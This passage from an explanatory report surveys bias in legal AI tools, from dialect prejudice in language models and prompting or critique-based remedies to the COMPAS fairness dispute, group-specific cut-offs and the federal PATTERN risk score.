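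California's law is much weaker than the one in this calculation. Prosecutors choose the specific charges at the second review, when they can see the full file, so they can still reduce a felony to a misdemeanour, as happened in one of Shaffer's examples. An office can also run the first review on the narrative alone, without the criminal history, so that the prosecutor has no prior convictions to discount at that stage. But the second review limits the benefit of masking as well as the harm Shaffer describes, because it gives biased prosecutors a chance to act on race.

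The net effect of masking race probably depends on the office and the period. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, studied how North Carolina prosecutors reduced charges to spare people mandatory prison sentences. In the 1990s they did this less often for Black defendants than for white ones, but in recent years they have done it more often. Masking might have helped Black defendants in the first period and harmed them in the second. Individual prosecutors also differ widely. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) estimate that a prosecutor one standard deviation below the average reduces the racial gap in incarceration by 1.3 percentage points, about 40% of the gap. An office with no average gap, as San Francisco seemed to be, could therefore have some prosecutors who widen the gap and others who narrow it, and masking would restrain both.

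A model without access to race loses the same ability to adjust. Shaffer cites research showing that an algorithm with access to race can learn to weigh the same fact differently for different groups. Shaffer also cites a study of college admissions in which hiding race from the algorithm increased disparities. A model that predicts reoffending could, for example, learn that a drug conviction is weaker evidence of future offending for people from heavily policed areas. It can learn this only if its labels reflect the difference, and labels based on later arrests in the same areas may not.

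## Filtering and instructing general-purpose language models in legal tasks

A court that uses a commercial language model can reword its questions and check the answers. The model's developer can also train it to avoid prejudiced statements. These methods can remove openly prejudiced language, and in some tests they narrowed gaps between groups. But the same instruction can reduce bias in one model and increase it in another. Most studies of legal tasks measure bias without trying to reduce it.

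### Four tools and what they can detect

In feedback training, human raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. If the raters reject racist answers, the model learns to avoid them or to refuse to answer. This method can only correct faults that the raters notice.

An output filter is a separate program that checks each answer before it reaches the user. It can block a slur or rewrite a sentence that links a person's background to crime. It would not flag a recommendation of 14 months in prison, even if the model would have recommended 12 months for a defendant from another background in a similar case.

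An instruction is text added to the prompt, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore race and sex. It does not detect bias, so someone has to test separately whether it works.

A counterfactual test, like the name swaps in the Indian bail cases, can detect unequal treatment in a single case. The tool can then remedy it by averaging the model's answers to the original and swapped versions. If a model recommends 14 months for a Black defendant and 12 for a white one on the same facts, the tool can report 13 for both. The average no longer depends on the stated race, but proxies and a skewed criminal history can still affect it, as they can with swapped copies in training data. Covering every combination of two sexes and four racial groups requires running the model eight times per case.

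Dialect is harder to swap than a name, because the user would have to rewrite what a witness said.

### Dialect and hypothetical verdicts

The best-known evidence that feedback training can miss a bias comes from research on dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. *Nature* published the work in August 2024 as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

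The team used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "be feelin too real", in a tweet about bad dreams, was translated as "feel too real". The team asked each model about the writer of each text, without mentioning race in the prompts, and compared the answers for the two dialects. They repeated this with tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, and combined the results.

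One experiment gave the models a text in African American English or standard English as the only evidence against a person accused of an unspecified crime, then compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. In another experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder and the models chose between life and death. They chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. The difference was in the same direction for every model family, except for the base version of T5 in the murder experiment.

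The experiment shows that dialect alone can shift a model's choice when the model has almost no other information. These rates do not estimate what would happen in a real case, because no court convicts someone over an unrelated tweet and a sensible assistant would refuse to answer. Dialect might matter less if the model also had a file full of evidence.

To study feedback training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group openly, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, whose top adjectives included "brilliant" and "passionate". When the only cue was dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that was not statistically significant, and GPT-3.5's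 top adjectives included "lazy" and "aggressive".

The open prejudice largely disappeared, but the covert kind did not. This comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than the feedback. Larger models understood the dialect better, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. Hofmann and colleagues think developers filter out open racism because people recognise it, while few people notice prejudice about dialect.

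### Dialect tests on newer models

The covert bias persists. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of standard German.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, reused the 2,019 American tweets to test Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The team measured the gap as the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they judged the standard English tweets more articulate, with a gap between 0.59 and 0.69.

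The gaps generally grew when both tweets appeared in the same prompt, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This could matter in law because a user may well ask a model which of two witnesses is more believable. A test that shows the model one statement at a time would underestimate the bias in that task.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried two remedies, fine-tuning and prompting. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to give each African American English tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the gap between ratings of the two versions shrank for half the traits. When it rated the tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The paper is inconsistent about which traits improved, listing "sophistication" among the improvements in one place and among the traits that got worse in another. Instructing the model to rate fairly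 sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the effect varied from run to run.

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) compared three remedies, one of which resembles an output filter. In that remedy, one model call writes an answer, a second looks for stereotypes and unsupported assumptions in it, and a third rewrites it. The tasks included choosing adjectives for a writer, suggesting a job for them and deciding whether to trust them. Another language model scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score for African American English minus the average for standard English.

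| Model | No remedy | Told to ignore dialect | Told to check its reasoning for bias | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Critique and revision reduced the gap by 81% for Claude and 57% for Llama. The simple instruction helped Claude but made Llama worse. Without the instruction, Llama entrusted an important task to 11 of 15 writers of standard English and 7 of 15 writers of African American English. With it, the number for African American English fell to 4. When Llama had to check its reasoning first, it entrusted the task to 14 writers of standard English and 2 writers of African American English.

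Some of Claude's improvement came from refusals. After it was instructed to check its reasoning, it began to decline tasks such as choosing adjectives to describe a stranger's character. Those refusals are sensible, but they do not show that Claude would treat the two dialects alike in a task it agreed to do.

This small study used only 15 sentence pairs, and in some the two sentences barely differ, such as "what's coming next" and "what's comin next". The model that scored the answers could have its own dialect bias. No task required a verdict, and nobody appears to have repeated Hofmann and colleagues' conviction and death-sentence experiments on newer models.

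*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* presents a related method that does address verdicts. A second model acts as a defence lawyer and raises doubts, such as self-defence, one round at a time until it establishes one. The method needs no extra training. It targets a lean towards guilt that affects defendants in general, so reducing wrongful "guilty" predictions overall would not necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

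Other remedies work inside the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies activation steering to dialect bias, which adjusts a model's internal numbers while it produces an answer. A court that can only send text to a company's model cannot use this method.

### Instructions to ignore race and sex

Early evidence on instructions was encouraging. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote 70 yes-or-no questions about hypothetical people, on matters such as parole, work visas and loans, with "yes" always the better outcome for the person. They varied age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts for Claude 2.0, a model from Anthropic, where the team worked.

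Claude 2.0 was more likely to decide in favor of women, non-binary people and non-white people than white men, and less likely to decide in favor of older people. The effect of race was much smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of stating race, and it was no longer statistically significant for Black people. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discrimination before deciding, reduced the differences, and Tamkin and colleagues say such instructions removed the vast majority of them.

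Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, adapted 65 of these questions and added a version of each without race or gender to get a blind answer for comparison. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a small version of Alibaba's Qwen.

They measured each answer in logits, the natural log of the odds of "yes" against "no". Zero means a 50% chance of yes, and 1.34 means 79%. The table shows how far the answers were from the blind ones on average, in either direction.

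| Prompt | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender stated, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Blind version added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions partly reduced the systematic differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people. Every instruction also moved the answers further from the blind answers, and in several cases the models became more likely to answer yes for everyone. In parole decisions, this would narrow the racial gap but also release more people, a policy change that nobody requested.

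A large change in a logit doesn't always change the decision. An increase from 5 to 8.85 raises the chance of yes from 99.3% to 99.99%, but the answer is yes either way. The same increase from −2 would turn a likely no into a likely yes.

Christian and Mazor got better results by giving each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had produced from the blind version. Both models usually adopted that answer. The distance fell below its level without any instruction, and no group had a statistically significant advantage. But a user who already has the blind answer could use it directly, which amounts to masking the input and has the same problem with proxies. When the models were left to decide whether to consult a copy, they did so in at most 35% of cases, and Qwen usually left gendered pronouns in the text it sent.

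In these tests, stating a person's race helped Black people, whereas in Hofmann and colleagues' tests the dialect alone hurt them. Similarly, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) found in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* that models were more likely to judge a claim fair when its subject was non-binary and less likely when the subject was male. An auditor who tests only openly stated traits could conclude that a model favours a group that it penalises when the cues are indirect. However, in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side test, naming the dialect increased the bias against it in two of the three models.

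### Changed details in Chinese criminal cases

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the largest counterfactual test in law, uses 1,100 real Chinese criminal judgments. The team changed one detail at a time, producing 177,100 versions. The 65 kinds of detail included the defendant's sex, ethnicity and wealth, the judge's age, and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The team left out cases in which the law makes the changed detail relevant, such as occupation in a bribery case. They asked 16 language models for a prison sentence.

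They compared each document only with altered versions of itself, so differences between crimes could not explain the result. For each detail, they estimated the average percentage change in the sentence. Some changes will look significant by chance when a study makes this many comparisons. With 96 comparisons and a threshold of 10%, about ten would pass even if a model had no bias. The chance of k or more passing is

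P = sum from l = k to 96 of C(96, l) × 0.1^l × 0.9^(96 − l)

where C(96, l) is the number of ways to choose l comparisons from 96. If 20 passed, for example, P would be about 0.001. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which may not be quite true.

At the setting with the least randomness, 14 of 15 models had more significant results than chance would explain. The models generally gave shorter sentences to women and tended to give longer ones to people whose household registration was rural, when those details mattered. Earlier research found both patterns in human courts. But details that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as sexual orientation, also affected some models, so court records can't be the only source of the bias.

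The models' sentences were also very inaccurate, with an average error of 65 months. Hu and colleagues found that more accurate models had more biases, and suggest that models learn real sentencing patterns and real inequities together. Part of this finding may be due to how they measured bias. They counted statistically significant effects, and a model whose answers vary less at random will produce more of these even if its biases are no larger.

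The study did not test a remedy. When the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, fewer biases were significant. This is not an improvement for defendants, because random variation makes a gap harder to detect without necessarily making it smaller, and it leads to different sentences for similar people. Newer and larger models were no less biased than older and smaller ones.

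Counterfactual tests can mislead because language models also react to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of changing a marker with the effect of a paraphrase. On 50 medical questions about treating pain, an apparent racial bias in GPT-2 did not hold up under an adjusted version of this comparison, and two modern models showed no racial effect at all. A gender bias in guesses about people's occupations did hold up. An auditor of a legal model can add the same check by rewording each case without changing any facts and measuring how much the recommended criminal sentence changes.

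### Sentencing and custody in 2026

In one of two smaller studies of newer models, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) asked five models to sentence a person who had stolen from patients and was described as either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor an average of 3.14 years and the receptionist 2.08. For three of the other four models, the average sentences for the doctor and receptionist differed by about three months or less. Each average comes from only ten answers, and Liu did not vary race or sex or test a remedy.

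Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable sentence in up to 30 attempts. Refusing can prevent a biased answer, but models can refuse unevenly. In another of Liu's scenarios, two models refused to rate the character of a woman who had been assaulted without ever consenting, but rated a woman who had consented at first and then withdrawn consent. If refusals similarly differed between groups, the safeguard itself would create a disparity in who gets help.

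In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) asked four models how to divide the care of children after a divorce under Czech law. In each prompt one parent had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, so a small gap between Parent1 and Parent2 could reflect those facts. The table shows the average share of care for the parent with the problem.

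| Model | Adam | Eve | Gap with names (points) | Gap with neutral labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3% | 48.9% | 17.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5% | 33.0% | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4% | 35.4% | 4.0 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Neutral labels appear to remove most of the gap for three of the four models. The team meant the labels as a baseline, but a user could adopt them as a simple remedy.

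However, a recording error may explain part of Claude's large gap. When Eve had been violent towards Adam, her recorded share averaged 68%, whereas the violent parent received about 30% when the labels were neutral. A share of 68% would make sense for Adam, so the software may have recorded some answers for the wrong parent. On the five problems that did not involve violence, controlling behaviour or moving the children away, Claude's averages were almost equal, at 36.5% for Adam and 36.1% for Eve. The final dataset generally omits the models' full answers, so the error is hard to confirm or rule out. Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and did not test their statistical significance.

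### One answer at a time

Suppose a model advises on bail for 200 comparable defendants, half of whom speak African American English. It recommends jail for 35 of the 100 who speak it and 30 of the 100 who don't. Every answer is polite and gives a plausible reason, so an output filter passes all 200. Nobody can tell from reading the answers which defendants received the five extra jail recommendations.

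Critique and revision can still reduce a disparity when the bias appears in the text. A reviewer can spot the assumption in an answer that calls a writer "lazy" for dropping a "g". Bias is much harder to spot in a bare "yes", a number of months or a reasonable-sounding appeal to flight risk.

Finding such a gap requires a log of many answers, along with each person's group. An auditor would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Hofmann and colleagues' conviction experiment, at the usual 5% significance level. The groups would also need to have similar cases, or the auditor would have to adjust for the differences. Rerunning each case with the marker changed avoids this problem, but only for markers that the auditor can change without altering the rest of the case.

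### Records that a search never returned

Many legal tools search a collection of documents, then give the results to a language model. The search program typically turns the query and every document into vectors, ranks the documents by similarity to the query, and passes on the top few. A bias in the ranking affects the answer because it changes which documents the language model receives.

*Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (Dutta, 2026) was presented at a student workshop of the ACL conference on computational linguistics. It found that adding words for race to criminal justice searches moved records by an average of 1.82 to 7.44 places, depending on which of six models ranked them. Even a small move can matter near the cut-off, because if a tool passes on only ten records and a relevant one drops from eighth to twelfth, the language model never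 receives it.

A defence lawyer might ask a language model for earlier burglaries that used the same method as the one her client is accused of. If the model doesn't have a record that might point to another suspect, its summary can still be accurate, courteous and free of any mention of race, and an output filter will find nothing wrong with it. Instructing the model to be fair won't help either, because it can't summarise a record it doesn't have.

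Dutta's work is a thesis proposal, and its results come from synthetic data. Dutta plans to check them on real police records and to test remedies, including counterfactual augmentation and adversarial training of the ranking models. Until then, a developer can test the search by repeating it with the race words changed or removed and comparing the lists. Combining the lists would recover some of the missing records, but not those that rank low because of dialect, a street name or another proxy for race.

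## Changing the cut-offs of criminal risk scores

A criminal risk score estimates the chance that police will arrest a person again. Using a different cut-off for each group can make error rates equal, but people with the same score then get different treatment depending on their group.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, a commercial program from the company then called Northpointe, rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. One of them, Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and then dropped them, scored 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools and had previous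 convictions for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

Two cases are weak evidence, but the totals showed a similar pattern. Among defendants with no new charge, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants above low risk. Among those with a new charge, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The program was wrong about equally often for both groups, but it more often overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants.

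Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge needs to know what a score means, and the company said that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who scored above the low-risk range were later charged again. Both sides' figures were correct, but they disagreed about which figures should be equal for the two groups.

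### Why the two tests conflict

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova explained the conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) with a formula that holds for any cut-off:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool flagged as high risk. The base rate p is the share of the group with a new arrest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag.

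The formula comes from counting flags in a group of N people. The tool correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) of them and makes (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for each correct one. Dividing the total number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without a new arrest gives the FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must differ.

In this invented example, the scores are strictly calibrated, so in each group, 60% of the people with a score of 60% are arrested again.

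| Score | Group a: people | Group a: new arrest | Group b: people | Group b: new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 25 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 40 |

Suppose a score of 60% or more counts as high risk. The tool flags 50 people in group a, 35 of whom are arrested again, and 20 people in group b, 14 of whom are arrested again. The predictive value is 70% in both groups, as Northpointe would want, but the false positive rate is 30% in group a (15 of 50) and 10% in group b (6 of 60). The formula gives the same rates, 1 × 3/7 × 0.70 = 0.30 for group a and 2/3 × 3/7 × 0.35 = 0.10 for group b.

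Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for whole scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required strict calibration, as in the example above. They also required that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, call it x, and that people without it have the same average score in both groups, call it y. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

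p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

This has to hold for both groups with the same x and y. If the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, meaning the score predicts every case perfectly. An imperfect score must then fail at least one of the three requirements.

The proofs rule out exact equality, but the gaps can be small when the base rates are close. The proofs also use recorded base rates, and do not show whether arrests measure offending equally well in both groups.

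### A separate cut-off for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 paper gave the standard definition of equalised odds and described how to achieve it after training. The developer calculates the true and false positive rates that each possible cut-off would produce in each group, then looks for a pair of cut-offs, one for each group, that makes the rates match.

In the example, raising the cut-off for group a to 80% lowers its false positive rate to 10% (5 of 50), the same as in group b. But 25 people in group a with a score of 60% then no longer count as high risk, while ten people in group b with the same score still do.

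Equalised odds also requires the miss rates to match, but they are now 60% in group a and 65% in group b. No cut-off can catch more people in group b without adding false positives, so if the false positive rate is to stay at 10%, the predictions for group a have to get worse. Hardt, Price and Srebro do this by randomising some of the predictions. The developer could apply the 80% cut-off to a random five-sixths of group a and flag one in ten of the rest at random, ignoring their scores. Group a would then have a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 65%, the same as group b.

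This is levelling down again, and a judge would have trouble explaining to a defendant that he is in jail because of a lottery. A court that cared mainly about false positives could stop after the first step and accept the small gap in miss rates.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to estimate how much less crime a court would prevent if it equalised rates across groups. They first proved that a court that wants only to prevent as much crime as possible while detaining a fixed number of people does best with a single cut-off for everyone. If it must also equalise detention rates or false positive rates, its best rule generally uses a different cut-off for each group.

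They then compared these rules with the single cut-off, assuming that the court detains 30% of defendants. In the table, "low-risk" detainees are those whom the court would have released under the single cut-off.

| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Low-risk share of detainees |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |
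| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |

The drawback arises because the number of detainees is fixed. For every higher-risk Black defendant whom the new rule releases, the court has to detain someone with a lower score, usually a white defendant.

Critics can reply that the estimate relies on the disputed arrest record, because it counts violent crime as new arrests for violent offences. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of the 7% reflects a difference in arrests rather than conduct. Equal false positive rates would then increase violent crime by less than 7%, though the calculation can't show how much less.

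### Older and newer methods on the same data

Researchers have since tried many other corrections on the COMPAS data. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight established methods with eight that use a language model. They trained new models to predict reoffending from 6,172 COMPAS records, so their results apply to those models, not to Northpointe's own scores.

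They treated "no reoffending" as the positive outcome, so their equal opportunity gap is the difference between races in how often the model correctly cleared people who did not reoffend. This measures the same disparity as the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. They found a gap of 24 percentage points, close to ProPublica's 21. The table shows some of their results.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
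|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.6% | 23.6 |
| Equalise error rates after training | 60.5% | 2.2 |
| Change only predictions near the cut-off | 63.8% | 4.1 |
| Weaken the link with race in the training data | 64.3% | 5.8 |
| Language model, no examples | 64.3% | 77.8 |
| Language model, average of eight corrections | 59.0% | 49.1 |

The second row shows the method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. It nearly closes the gap but lowers accuracy by 4 points, which is a lot when always predicting "no reoffending" would be right about 54% of the time. The third and fourth methods removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The usual software for the Hardt, Price and Srebro method flips some predictions at random, as in the lottery above, which probably explains part of its larger loss of accuracy. Changing only the predictions near the cut-off has much the same effect as moving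 each group's cut-off slightly.

So a court that accepted a gap of 4 to 6 points could avoid most of the loss in accuracy. These figures don't contradict the Broward County estimate, because accuracy counts every error equally, whereas Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted violent crime. But they share its weakness, since both measure reoffending from the record.

The language model methods turn each record into a sentence and prompt the model for a prediction, usually after showing it 16 solved examples. Choosing the examples carefully helped, but the smallest gap any of these methods achieved was 18.5 points, with an accuracy of 60.4%. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Li and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5, only on income data. The established methods did better there too, but the 49-point gap may not apply to newer models on criminal data.

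Earlier studies reported better results for language models. Li and colleagues think this is because those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched to test sets with the natural mix of people, the measured equal opportunity gap grew by 50% on average.

Part of that growth may be noise. The equal opportunity gap compares only people with the positive outcome, so changing the mix of groups should not change it on average. But a random sample of 512 people from the income data would include only about 20 women with high incomes, and a rate calculated from 20 people varies a lot by chance. Because the researchers reported the size of each gap without its direction, chance differences make the average gap look larger instead of canceling out.

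### Can equal rates harm the group they are meant to help?

*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from medicine in which a single cut-off produces different error rates for different groups. Screening for diabetes takes time and money, and it typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. If doctors used that cut-off for everyone, they would miss 1.7% of the white patients who have diabetes but less than 0.1% of the Asian patients who have it.

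Doctors could make both miss rates 0.7% by screening white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. White patients with a risk of 1% would then get a test that is not worth having, while Asian patients with a risk of 2% would go without one they need. The change would make some people in both groups worse off, and its only benefit would be equal miss rates.

This argument applies less neatly to criminal risk scores because a high-risk defendant wants to be released, whereas a high-risk patient benefits when the doctor identifies the risk. Raising the cut-off for Black defendants clearly helps those whom the court then releases. It harms the victims of any extra crimes and, if the number of jail places is fixed, the white defendants who are jailed instead. Whether Black people as a group lose depends on how many of the victims are Black and on how one weighs a crime against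 weeks in jail. The example shows that equal error rates do not guarantee a benefit, but it doesn't establish whether they would do harm in a bail court.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not claim that the most efficient rule is always best. In another example, an imaginary city has $10,000 to spend on rides to court, so that fewer people go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, and their rides cost more. The most efficient plan gets 730 more people to court but gives Black residents only about 30% of the rides. An equal split gets 710 more people to court, 20 fewer than the most efficient plan. In a survey of 144 Americans, only 19% chose the most efficient plan, and the equal split was the most popular option.

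### PATTERN, the score used in US federal prisons

PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs) shows how these ideas work in practice. Congress required a risk assessment for federal prisoners in the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN adds up points for 15 factors, including age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and programmes completed. A general scale predicts any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, and a violent scale predicts an arrest for violence. Cut-offs turn the points into four levels, from minimum to high.

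The levels affect how soon people leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales can earn 15. Prisoners at medium or high risk also have to petition the warden before they can use their credits, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

PATTERN already has separate scales and cut-offs for men and women, but not for different racial groups. The scales are separate because men's and women's risk factors differ. A shared scale could treat women unfairly because scores that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note.

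#### Removing features

The first attempt to reduce racial disparities changed the inputs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), in January 2020 officials removed two features that might carry bias: age at first arrest or conviction, and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily to begin the sentence. Someone in jail awaiting trial can't surrender voluntarily, so the second feature could have carried disparities in bail into the prison score. Removing both features reduced predictive accuracy by about 1%.

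Critics also wanted the department to stop counting violations of supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison, as reoffending. They expected these violations to count unfairly against Black and Hispanic people. The department found that 7.9% of white people, 7.3% of Black people and 7.5% of Hispanic people were counted as reoffending only because of such a violation. It kept the violations because removing them would have increased the potential racial disparity. The figures support that decision, although similar violation rates don't prove that officers treated similar conduct alike.

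The U.S. Department of Justice called PATTERN neutral because its AUC was nearly the same for every race, for example 0.80 for white men and 0.78 for Black men on the general scale. This was weak evidence, because AUC by race measures only how well the score ranks people within each group. If the prison service added ten points to every Black man's score, the AUC for Black men would stay the same, but many more of them would cross the cut-off.

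Later reviewers found that the version without the two features predicted differently by race, and they also found scoring errors that led the department to rebuild the tool. An NPR investigation reported that such flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. The department said that the rebuilt version, 1.3, would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias, according to an NPR story on the broadcaster GPB's website. In the same story, the law professor Melissa Hamilton said that disparities were almost inevitable in a tool based on criminal history, prison discipline and education, unless it corrected for bias in the institutions behind those records.

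#### Moving the cut-offs for everyone

In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut-offs on the general scales, which remained the same for all races. Under the old cut-offs, the false positive rate among men released in the 2017 fiscal year was 50% for Black men and 24% for white men. Among men released in 2019, the rates under the new cut-offs were 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. The gap narrowed from 26 percentage points to 22. The miss rate rose from 14% to 23% for Black men and from 28% to 37% for white men, as expected with a higher cut-off. The two sets of men differ, so the new cut-offs may not account for the whole change.

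The figures for 2019 come from the latest review available, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison before PATTERN came into use. The reviewers calculated their scores from prison records. The table shows the general scale for men. The last column compares each group with white men who have the same score.

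| Group | New arrest or return | Predictive value | False positive rate | Miss rate | Difference at the same score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | 72% | 19% | 37% | |
| Black | 50.0% | 66% | 41% | 23% | −6.6 |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | 66% | 23% | 39% | −4.3 |
| Asian | 27.7% | 67% | 12% | 37% | −9.3 |
| Native American | 72.4% | 83% | 41% | 25% | +12.5 |

Black men reoffended 6.6 percentage points less often than white men with the same score, so the scale overestimates their risk relative to white men. It underestimates the risk of Native American men by a larger amount. Among women with the same score, Black women reoffended 7.9 points less often than white women, and Native American women 11.1 points more often. Since the previous review, the overestimate had grown for Black men and women and shrunk for Hispanic men.

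PATTERN therefore fails both tests from the COMPAS dispute. Chouldechova's formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the false positive gap comes from base rates. If Black men had the same base rate as white men (43.2%), and their predictive value and miss rate stayed the same, their false positive rate would be about 30%, which would close a little under half of the gap.

Lowering Black men's general scores until equal scores meant equal risk would also reduce their false positives, so both sides of that dispute would want this change. For Native American men, the two aims conflict. Calibration would raise their scores and therefore their false positive rate, which is already as high as that of Black men.

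On the violent scale, Black men reoffended 4.9 points more often than white men with the same score. A prisoner must be at minimum or low risk on both scales to earn the extra credit, so calibrating both would hurt Black men on the violent scale and help them on the other. The review does not estimate how many people would gain or lose their credit.

#### What the reviewers proposed

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, says its main concern about PATTERN is that groups with equal scores reoffend at different rates. It gives less weight to differences in false positive rates, because they partly reflect different base rates, and it accepts that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. It also says that differences in the share of each group at each risk level need not indicate bias. On PATTERN's general scale, 59% of Black men and 38% of white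 men were at medium or high risk.

In its previous review, the National Institute of Justice considered redefining reoffending, changing the tool's input data and changing the model. Adjusting the scores or cut-offs by race would be the most direct correction, but American courts closely scrutinise explicit uses of race. The agency has brought in another statistician and is still looking for a method.

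None of this had led to a new version of PATTERN by January 2026, when GAO reported that version 1.3 was still the latest. The next review was due to cover people released from October 2019 to September 2020, including the first to leave prison after PATTERN came into use. Its results will be hard to interpret because the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed both early releases and arrests.

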